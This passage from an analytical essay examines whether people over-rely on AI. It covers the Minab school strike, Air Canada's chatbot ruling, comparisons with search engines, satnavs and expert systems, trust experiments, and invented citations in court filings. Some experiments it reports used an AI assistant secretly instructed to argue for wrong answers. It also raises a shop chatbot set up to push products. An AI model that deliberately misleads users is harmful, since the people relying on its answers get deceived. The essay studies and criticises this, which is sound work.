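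Much of what reporters have learned about the school describes a failure that could have happened without AI. The New Arab reports that the building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that satellite images from three years later show a fence between the two. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems weren't connected. The Office of Senator Kaine's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026) asks the Pentagon why the school stayed on the target list for years after that warning. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

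Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake. His sources, who include former military officials, say the compound was a fixed target that would have come from a list that people had built up over decades. An internet search would have found the school, and software that compares satellite images might have detected the new walls. His sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

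The evidence for overreliance on AI is weaker. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that old intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed to the strike. O'Connor mentions several similar press reports. But neither article identifies a software recommendation that an officer accepted and should have questioned. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

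The most specific report, from CNN, found that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's account places the warnings in the targeting platform itself. If that is right, the commanders relied too much on the target list and overrode the software's correct warnings about it, which is close to the opposite of automation bias.

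AI may still have contributed by speeding up planning. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, so mistakes will follow. Reviewers at the software company had a similar problem because AI doubled the amount of code they had to read.

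But the shortage of time was partly a choice. Spending an hour reviewing each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour day, and according to Albergotti, thousands of people help to build the military's target lists. Many of them may not have been qualified to review targets, but the compound had been there for years, and analysts could have looked at it again before the war.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are a good reason to be careful with at least the version of Maven that the Pentagon tested. They have little bearing on Minab, where the reported error was an old database entry rather than a misread image.

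Whether the military was negligent, relied too much on the software, or both also depends on how it had set the software up. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that planners can choose which data such a platform uses and have it prompt for extra checks when the data are old. If they gave it outdated data without setting up that prompt, they were careless in an ordinary way and also relied too much on its output.

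Minab fits the weak version of the critics' premise, because people who could have stopped a strike let it go ahead with far too few safeguards. But it would fit just as well if the target list had been on paper, so on present evidence it is a poor example of a danger specific to AI.

Elish's idea is a reason to be careful with both accounts of the strike. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. That may be true, but it also shifts blame from an expensive system to unnamed analysts. Blaming the AI would be just as convenient for the commanders who reportedly ignored the warnings. By July, the Associated Press (2026) was describing an "accountability vacuum", which it attributed to the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's politicisation of the attack.

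### When a chatbot carries an institution's name

When an institution puts its name on a system it relies on, the public can come to rely on that system too. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. When Air Canada refused to pay, he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal rejected these arguments in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

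It's hard to accuse Moffatt of overreliance. An airline ought to know its own refund policy, so he had better reason to believe an answer given under its name than one from a general chatbot. He could have checked the answer against another page of the same website, but he had no obvious reason to trust that page more.

Researchers do not know whether an institution's name generally makes people check an AI system's answers less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with AI answers that may be wrong. It finds few direct studies of chatbots offered by organisations and calls the effect of a branded interface "understudied". Most of its evidence comes from related situations, such as quizzes and simulated advice. A fairly simple experiment could test the effect by showing people the same right and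 wrong answers with and without a bank's logo and recording who looks them up.

Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring three things separately: whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people acted on answers, but few measured doubt directly. The distinction matters because a warning might help bank customers who never doubt the chatbot, but probably won't help those who doubt it and can't find an independent source for the bank's own rules.

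Organisations mostly respond with a general disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes, but the review finds only weak and mixed evidence that such disclaimers work. The same organisation may also advertise the chatbot as reliable, which Blanchard and colleagues suggest could cancel out the disclaimer. Disclaimers also seem to offer little legal protection. Blanchard and colleagues point to the Air Canada ruling and to courts that have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, which the courts treated as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool.

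An institution that is liable for its chatbot's wrong answers has a reason to check the answers before customers see them. That reason is weak when a wrong answer costs an airline C$800 and few customers would go to a tribunal to claim the money.

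## Whether chatbots invite more reliance than search engines, GPS and expert systems

*Credibility and Computing Technology*, an essay that predates modern chatbots, describes users as generally trusting a computer until it gives them wrong information. If people rely on chatbots for the same reasons and to the same degree, the critics are describing a new example of an old problem. The problem is probably getting worse, though, if something about chatbots makes people rely on them more than on earlier computers.

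The obvious comparisons are with search engines, satnavs (GPS navigation devices and apps) and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written with the help of specialists, for example to diagnose an infection. They differ in ways that could affect reliance:

| | Search engine | Satnav | Expert system | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A list of pages | A route | Usually one recommendation | One answer |
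| Visible sources | Yes | No | Sometimes the rules it applied | Sometimes links |
| Visible limits | Finds pages that others wrote | Gives directions | Covers one specialty | Few |
| Conversation | No | No | The program asks and the user answers | Yes |
| When an error shows | At once, if the pages disagree | Usually during the journey | Often late | Often late or never |

Experiments have compared AI answers directly with search. The comparisons with GPS and expert systems are indirect, because nobody seems to have given the same people the same wrong advice from a chatbot and from a GPS or expert system. These comparisons are instead based on separate studies from different decades, with different tasks and participants.

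### The same answer under two labels

The largest of the search experiments changed only what people believed about who wrote the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine queries, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. All the text came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above many search results. One group was told that AI had written the answers. Another saw the same words laid out like an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written them. Other groups saw the AI answers with an extra feature, such as reference links. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale.

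| Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search label instead of the AI label | +0.04 |
| Reference links added to the AI answer | +0.09 |
| Colours showing how certain each statement was | −0.16 |
| Negative instead of positive feedback from other users | −0.21 |

The AI label lowered trust slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. When Li and Aral reshuffled the groups at random, a difference this large appeared 27 per cent of the time. The label had a larger effect on people's willingness to share the answer with a friend (0.14 points), and the same test showed that chance alone would rarely produce it.

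Two of the nine answers contained mistakes that Google's AI had made by itself. The answer about how governments fight inflation included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation. Inflation was also the only topic on which the AI label significantly lowered trust. With nine topics, that could easily be a coincidence, but the label may have made people read more critically when there was a mistake to find.

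Reference links raised trust whether or not they were valid. In seven of the answers, Li and Aral could replace a valid link with a broken or irrelevant one. People trusted the answers with a bad link about as much as those with valid links. They spent roughly six seconds longer on a page when it had links, but showed no sign of noticing the bad ones.

Li and Aral conclude that using highlights to show uncertainty lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but the evidence is less clear than that suggests. Orange marked statements that conflicted with other evidence online, green marked statements with a valid reference, and no group saw green alone. People trusted answers with only orange 0.34 points less than answers with both colours. If they saw the two versions about equally often, the version with both colours must have had almost no effect on trust. In any case, a careful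 reader should trust a statement less when other sources contradict it.

The "ordinary search" in this experiment was a featured snippet, a box in which Google displays a single answer taken from a web page. Participants saw no list of links, so the experiment measures how the word "AI" affects trust and can't show whether people rely more on a chatbot than on a page of search results.

### A wrong answer about a Toyota

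In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) varied the tool people used. They asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so each choice had a correct answer. Some participants used a search engine that returned a list of links. The others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model from OpenAI, that answered in sentences. It could not hold a conversation, which kept the two conditions as similar as possible.

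On the first four choices, both groups were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the AI group took 1.6 minutes per choice and the search group 3.4. The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the fifth choice because the model tended to give the car's cargo space with the back seats up, when the task called for the space with the seats folded down. On this choice, 93 per cent of the search group chose the right car, compared with 47 per cent of the AI group.

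All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the AI tool chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. Many of the 27 had pasted in the whole question and asked nothing else. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate figures. The AI group rated their tool as highly for reliability as the search group rated theirs, so the people it misled apparently didn't realize its answer was wrong.

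The researchers chose a question on which the AI was prone to error and the search engine wasn't, so the gap between 93 and 47 per cent doesn't measure how much more gullible people are with AI. About half of the AI group had wrong information, while most of the search group evidently found the right figures. The experiment shows that people follow a wrong answer from an AI tool when nothing about it looks odd, but testing whether they would have resisted the same wrong figure in the top search result would require planting the error in both.

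Using the AI tool may also have been a sensible choice. If one comparison in 50 were as likely to cause a mistake as the one with the 4Runner, a person using the AI tool would make about one more mistake over 100 comparisons than a person using the search engine, but would save three hours. Someone buying a fleet of vans should probably spend the three hours. The participants had little reason to spend extra time, because they earned a flat $4 whichever car they picked.

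In a second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool to make three similar choices. The model again tended to get the last one wrong. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because its token probabilities were available. For some participants, any measurement with a probability of 50 per cent or less appeared in red. Others also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the third choice, 26 per cent of people who saw no colours were right, compared with 53 per cent of those who saw only red and 58 per cent of those who saw both.

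The red figures helped by prompting people to ask again. But asking again was almost guaranteed to work in this experiment, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the difficult pair. It would help less with today's best models, which usually repeat their mistakes, at least on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

Colouring each token by its probability may also be a poor way to show which answers need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked token by token checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. When uncertainty was marked for the whole answer, people reported searching the internet for 51 per cent of wrong answers and 40 per cent of right ones.

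### Lower trust and higher reliance

People in one experiment trusted AI answers slightly less than ordinary search results, by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, while people in the other followed every wrong answer the AI gave them. These results are compatible, partly because such a difference in trust is too small to change what many people do.

Search engines and chatbots also require different amounts of work. Suppose a woman thinks that web pages are right 92 per cent of the time and chatbots 90 per cent of the time. To compare the cargo space of two cars with a search engine, she has to open two or three pages anyway, and she will probably notice if one gives a different figure. A chatbot gives her both figures and tells her which car has more space. Checking that answer would take another two minutes, so she checks the chatbot less than the web pages, even though she trusts it less.

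A person's trust may help predict how they will use a given tool, even if average trust in two tools does little to predict which one people will check. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on warm and neutral chatbots, participants who trusted chatbots more answered correctly more often when the chatbot was right and less often when it was wrong.

Behaviour can also change while trust stays much the same. The coloured figures in the second car experiment roughly doubled accuracy on the hard choice, but people who saw them rated the tool's reliability at 3.8 or 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for people who didn't. Li and Aral do report that trust predicts behaviour, since people with more trust in AI answers clicked more and spent less time on the page. But trust accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in either measure. The click count also covered the whole page, including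 six rating questions.

### What people do with a list of links

Search engine users have to choose which page to believe, and many leave much of that choice to the search engine. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked students' eyes as they looked for answers on Google. Some students saw the results in Google's order, some with the top two swapped, and some with all ten in reverse. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant. Those who saw worse results at the top examined the page more closely but found fewer answers. The experiment had only 22 participants, all Cornell undergraduates, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007).

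A 2016 repeat of the experiment in Germany was more encouraging. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski found that position had more influence than relevance on where 25 students looked, but that relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. When the list was reversed, about half of the first clicks went to the bottom link, which Google had ranked first. Students shown the reversed list spent 38 seconds looking at the results, compared with 17 seconds for those shown the normal order. Most of the students were studying library science or a related subject, so they may have been unusually good at judging search results.

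People who trust a search engine's top link are already relying on an algorithm. Glick et al. find that a high rank attracts clicks mainly because people use the search engine's reputation in place of the reputations of individual websites. But a click commits them to very little, because a student who opens a useless page can see that it's useless and go back to the other nine results. A chatbot gives an answer without a list of alternatives.

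The difference between chatbots and search engines is shrinking, because search engines now answer questions themselves. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran over 11,000 real queries through Google and got an AI Overview for 42 per cent of them in the United States. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a study in which people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. In a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1 per cent of visits.

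These figures suggest that people rarely check AI summaries against their sources. They are weaker evidence that AI created the habit, since people clicked no ordinary result on 85 per cent of visits even when there was no summary. Many of them probably had no need to click, because the results page already showed what they wanted, such as the height of Ben Nevis.

People who skip the search results seem to get more of the harder questions wrong. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), an experiment on search assistants, about a third of participants looked at none of the results. They answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent for those who looked at some. Participants chose whether to look, so those who did may simply have been more careful. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (2026), an experiment by Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 36 participants still scanned the links below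 an AI summary in the usual way but engaged significantly more with the summary.

A reader who stops at the AI summary mostly loses the chance to see sources disagree. *The Rise of AI Search* analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers varied less than ordinary results in every category of information. The AI answers also linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones.

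### Drivers who followed the satnav

Satnavs are the usual example of overreliance that predates chatbots. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected news reports of 158 incidents since 2010 in which a navigation device played a part. Fifty-two people died in them. A woman who drove into a swamp explained that she was a stranger to the area and "just thought it was okay". Another driver turned onto a railway line beside a motorway slip road, drove ten kilometres along it, and jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

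A satnav has several of the features that supposedly make chatbots dangerous, since it offers a route without sources or reasons. In about half of the satnav incidents with a known technical cause, the device had missing or wrong information about a road, such as its surface or the height of a bridge. Drivers often carried on even though they had better evidence through the windscreen than a chatbot's user normally has.

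The incidents can't show how common this is, because they come from newspapers, which favour fatal or absurd cases. Nobody knows how many millions of journeys went well or how many drivers ignored a bad instruction. Among the incidents with enough information to tell, 78 per cent involved people who were not local. That fits the idea that people follow a machine more readily when they know less, but people also use satnavs more away from home.

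Some of the incidents involved distraction rather than too much trust in the device, as when a driver kills a cyclist while zooming in on the map. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half.

The biggest difference between satnavs and chatbots is what happens after a mistake. Drivers notice most wrong turns within minutes and usually only have to take a detour. Serious incidents tend to happen when the driver notices too late, with the bridge already overhead or the car stuck in mud miles from help. A parent who gets a wrong dose from a chatbot has no such early sign of the mistake before giving the medicine.

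### Expert systems that people followed and doctors ignored

Expert systems peaked in the 1980s, when commentators worried that users would reject them. The best-known example was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics. It did about as well as specialists in a blind evaluation but never went into routine use. A consultation meant typing answers to a long series of questions, when few hospital wards had a computer terminal. Doctors also had reason to wonder who would be liable if the program was wrong.

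Yet in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people wrong advice from an expert system on a series of cases, and 36 of them agreed with it every time. These 36 reported less mental effort than the other 35, remembered less afterwards and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concludes from this that they hardly studied the advice.

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms with computer advice. Correct advice made them more accurate, but incorrect advice made them far less accurate than they were with no advice.

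The two kinds of evidence are consistent if deciding to use a machine is separate from deciding whether to believe it. Most doctors chose not to use the programs, so they had no chance to follow mistaken advice. Dijkstra's participants already had the advice in front of them and only had to decide whether to believe it.

Expert systems also persuaded people without sounding human. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (1998), 84 people judged the same arguments to be more objective and rational when they were attributed to an expert system rather than a human adviser. They also thought a problem was easier when the system presented its advice as formal rules. In Liao and Sundar's experiment on health assistants, by contrast, a conversational style made people more likely to believe false answers. A machine can apparently gain credibility by seeming either coldly logical or friendly, so neither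 style is necessary for overreliance.

### What is new about chatbots

This evidence contradicts several claims about what is new about chatbots. Half of Dijkstra's participants accepted wrong advice every time, more than 20 years before ChatGPT. Satnavs and Google's featured snippets both gave people a single answer, which satnavs gave without sources and which few snippet readers would have checked. Overreliance doesn't require conversation either, since people in the car experiment followed all the mistakes of an AI tool that could not hold one.

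A more important change is that a chatbot has few visible limits. In a 1989 paper, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen used a simple probability model to show why such limits matter. Suppose a program is right 80 per cent of the time and its user 60 per cent. If she can't tell when it is likely to be wrong, and follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right about 70 per cent of the time. She would do better to always follow it. Using her own judgment helps only if she has some idea of where the program fails.

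Users of older software could tell roughly from its subject when to rely on it. A program for blood infections might fail on an unusual patient, as in Bundy's example, but no doctor would have asked it about a broken wrist, and no one asks a satnav for a child's dose of paracetamol. A chatbot will answer both questions in the same tone, and most of its answers will be good, so users get little warning when they move from a subject it handles well to one it doesn't.

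Another difference is that a chatbot often writes its answer for one person. Thousands of drivers meet the same map error and some report it, just as some readers of a bad web page leave comments. But if a chatbot makes up a dose for one parent, nobody else may ever see it. In their experiment, Li and Aral wanted to show how many users had found an answer helpful, but every AI answer is different, so they had to show how many had found AI answers *on the topic* helpful. Showing negative rather than positive feedback changed trust about five times as much as the AI label did, so feedback on the specific answer a person is reading would be useful if it were available.

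Chatbots also leave the user to decide what to mention. MYCIN asked for the facts it needed, which was tedious but made doctors unlikely to leave out something important. Current chatbots can ask questions too, but they usually answer without asking any, even if the user has left out a crucial detail, like the sudden onset of the headache in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

The largest change may be in how often people use the software. Hospitals had to pay for an expert system and doctors had to take the time to use it, whereas a chatbot is free and takes seconds to open. Even if people accept the same share of a chatbot's mistakes as Dijkstra's participants did of an expert system's, the total harm could be much greater because they ask it so many more questions. The benefits also grow with use, so chatbots are more consequential than expert systems but not necessarily worse.

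The evidence so far suggests that AI answers are quicker to use and give people fewer chances to notice an error, but it doesn't establish that people are more likely to accept a given mistake from a chatbot than from a search engine. When people do learn of an error, they react strongly. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants found out whether a chatbot's answer was correct and then rated how willing they were to use the chatbot or recommend it. The average rating for recommending it was 3.3 after a right answer and 1.6 after a wrong one. A warning from the chatbot about the answer's accuracy made no detectable difference. But the experimenters told participants which answers were wrong, and ordinary users seldom have anyone to do that.

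## Whether users learn to distrust a chatbot that makes errors

If users react strongly when they learn that a chatbot was wrong, experience might correct their overtrust. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) later judged that guess naive.

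It is reasonable to hope that users will learn to distrust a chatbot that makes errors, but they have to notice the error, blame the chatbot for it, and draw the right lesson. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his train leaves at 10.40, when it leaves at 10.20. He notices the error when he misses the train, but he might blame the railway or the way he worded his question. Even if he blames the chatbot, he might learn only that this one time was wrong, and miss other trains by trusting it again. He might also become too distrustful and stop asking it for cake recipes, where its advice is good.

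### An assistant with a track record

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of learning in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to the same size would be smoother. The questions were hard, and people got only about half of them right.

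Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. Hidden instructions told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question that the participant was very unsure about. Students learned the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment but never in the second.

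| Assistant's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence. With feedback they did, but most participants still switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would change their answers about 40 per cent of the time by chance, so the always-wrong assistant raised that rate by about 20 percentage points. When a question has only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, so participants who had worked out that the assistant was always wrong would have kept their own answer.

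The third experiment made persuasion much harder. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues used the one that each of 420 students had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), so everyone who switched was making a mistake. They also assigned feedback at random, and gave half the students a static hint ("The correct answer is...") instead of a conversation.

| Feedback | Assistant's record | Switched after a conversation | Switched after a hint |
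|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be chance, but the difference between 67 and 21 shows that people did learn. The 67 per cent abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of because an assistant with a perfect record told them to. Feedback protected people from the bad assistant but left them more exposed to the good one's first mistake. Their trust wasn't foolish, since four right answers are a reason to expect a fifth. But experience with a mostly reliable chatbot can't be expected to prepare anyone for its rare errors.

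Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". Most of their results fit this. In the second experiment, for example, people who had learned nothing about the assistant's record followed it about as often as people in the first who knew it was perfect. The third experiment fits less well. The switching rate was 67 per cent when a perfect record was confirmed and 38 per cent when nobody confirmed it, a difference that is unlikely to be chance with roughly 50 people in each group. A good record probably adds some trust when people start out sure of themselves.

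The assistant's record also affected how people treated the bare hints, so they don't seem to need a conversation to learn whether an adviser is reliable. They may judge its answers by how reliable it has been, as they would a weather forecast. Conversation made the assistant more persuasive regardless of its record.

### Doubting the claim but not the chatbot

Some people in the third experiment resisted the assistant's errors, although they received no feedback. In the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if it was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. People with the always-wrong assistant therefore rejected about half of its arguments. Yet in the fifth conversation these people followed it at least as often as people whose assistant had been right throughout.

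Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. This fails the second condition, that the user blames the chatbot. A woman who thinks "that can't be right" and moves on has avoided one error, but she will trust the next answer as much as before.

How well participants resisted errors also depended on how confident they were in their own answers. Across all four experiments, the assistant was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it if the participant had been 90 per cent confident, but only about one point more persuasive if they had been 50 per cent confident. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where this protection is weakest. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45 per cent of the answers that people gave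 with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

Even people who knew that the assistant had been wrong could not tell why. In the first experiment, those with the always-wrong assistant thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). The two explanations call for different responses. For example, someone who attributes a shopping assistant's bad advice to honest mistakes might double-check the prices, when the real problem is that the shop has set it up to push certain products.

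### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the AI with another participant for some people. Everyone got feedback, and advisers had been either always right or right half the time. Participants ended up with the adviser's answer in 83 per cent of conversations with the AI and 65 per cent of conversations with a human. These include conversations in which the adviser argued for what the participant already believed. In first conversations where the participant and adviser disagreed, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent of the time.

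A good record also helped the AI far more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had been right every time and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This does not show that people trust machines more than people. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, and 53 per cent of those with a human thought it was an AI. The human advisers were also amateurs who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. One explained that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Even when arguing for the correct answer, humans made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. False explanations make a record of correct answers less impressive,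 so a physics teacher would have been a fairer comparison.

Participants completed each of the four experiments in a single session and were not paid for correct answers. Pay might have made them more careful, as pay and feedback together did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The assistant's messages were also meant to persuade people of falsehoods, and most chatbot errors do not arise that way.

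### Four weeks with a chatbot that was nearly always right

A longer study points to a different problem, that using a chatbot might make people worse at noticing its mistakes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that could search the web, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

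People's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the chatbot's help. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the drop came from people mistaking fakes for real items.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents this as people getting worse at detecting misinformation on their own, but the evidence for that is thin. Participants also judged items at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, and that score fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. If their skills had declined, the loss should have shown up there too. Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependence and tiredness as possible reasons for the sharper drop later in the session. They also had no comparison group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so boredom could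 explain some of the drop.

MIT News reports that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. But the decline is an average for the whole group, so it doesn't show that those particular people got worse. The categories behind such figures are also loose. Rani and colleagues sorted participants by their written comments, and they use the same remark by one participant, P48, about having been "fairly passive", to illustrate both "growing skeptics" and "dependency developers".

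Participants saw almost no chatbot errors, because the researchers had tested 55 news items beforehand and removed the six that the chatbot got wrong. It was therefore sensible for participants to rely on it more over time. If a longer study with a control group did find a loss of skill, that would weaken the hopeful view that users learn to distrust a chatbot that makes errors. People who have stopped judging for themselves, like Bainbridge's plant operators, would struggle to notice when the chatbot eventually made a mistake.

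### How far distrust spreads

In one experiment, people's distrust of an AI tool tended to grow in proportion to the number of errors they saw. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people saw the tool make one, three or five mistakes in producing diagrams, then bid to use it. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

Mistakes on easy diagrams did not lower participants' bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones, with average bids of 23 and 25 cents. If a human draughtsman drew a simple square wrong, most people would doubt everything else he drew. That inference is less reliable for AI, because models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Participants may have understood this, or they may just have counted the mistakes.

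Some users blame themselves for a chatbot's errors. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's reactions to different kinds of error. After a factual error, about 12 per cent of responses blamed the user's own input or behaviour, and 9 per cent expressed distrust of the chatbot. Users who think they worded a question badly will probably reword it next time instead of checking the answer. Hallucinations led to more distrust (18 per cent) and less self-blame (4 per cent), but only 15 per cent of responses mentioned using the chatbot differently in future.

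*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) found that a chatbot can win back some trust by correcting its own mistake, although for some participants trust did not return to its earlier level. Others reinterpreted the chatbot's earlier friendliness as manipulation, so a factual error damaged their view of the whole relationship. They may have drawn too broad a lesson from the error, as people can also do in algorithm aversion, when they abandon a program that still does better than they do. Self-correction works only for errors that the chatbot detects, but users most need to learn about the errors it misses.

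### Invented citations in court

Lawyers ought to learn to distrust chatbots faster than most people. An opponent or a judge can look up a citation in minutes, a made-up case is plainly the fault of whoever failed to check it, and the penalty can be a fine and public embarrassment. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated content since April 2025. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such content, so the database leaves out fakes that nobody caught.

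The American figures below come from two counts of his data. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted all the cases, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted only those involving a lawyer.

| Year | All US cases | Cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 | 668 (to 27 July) | 361 (to 12 October) |

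Langham concludes that lawyers have not heeded the warnings. The totals can't establish that, because they count mistakes, not people who failed to learn from one. A lawyer who gets caught once and checks every citation afterwards stays in the database. Even if nobody repeated a mistake, the count would rise as more people tried AI.

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. Of the 1,492 American cases Vaquill found in October, 885 involved people representing themselves. Many of them have probably never written a brief, so they have no earlier mistake to learn from.

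Wider use must explain some of the growth, but how much is unclear. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, who are mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. That rise is small compared with the fourteenfold increase in American cases between 2024 and 2025, but the share of people who use AI is a poor guide to how many briefs they write with it. Courts and opponents have also become more alert to fakes, and Charlotin, who only began collecting cases in 2025, may have missed many earlier ones.

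The rate seems low, whatever the trend. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts it at about one documented case for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. Clio, which sells legal software, acknowledges the true number is almost certainly higher. The comparison also includes millions of cases in which nobody used AI, so it doesn't measure how often people who use AI fail to check its output. Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

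The number of recorded cases of hallucinations in legal filings has recently begun to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November, when the database held 2,334. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. If he is right, users may be checking the output no more than before.

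Part of the fall may come from delays in recording cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a worldwide total of about 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 of those after the December count. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

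The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A clerk can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. As obvious fakes disappear, lawyers may get less feedback on the errors that remain.

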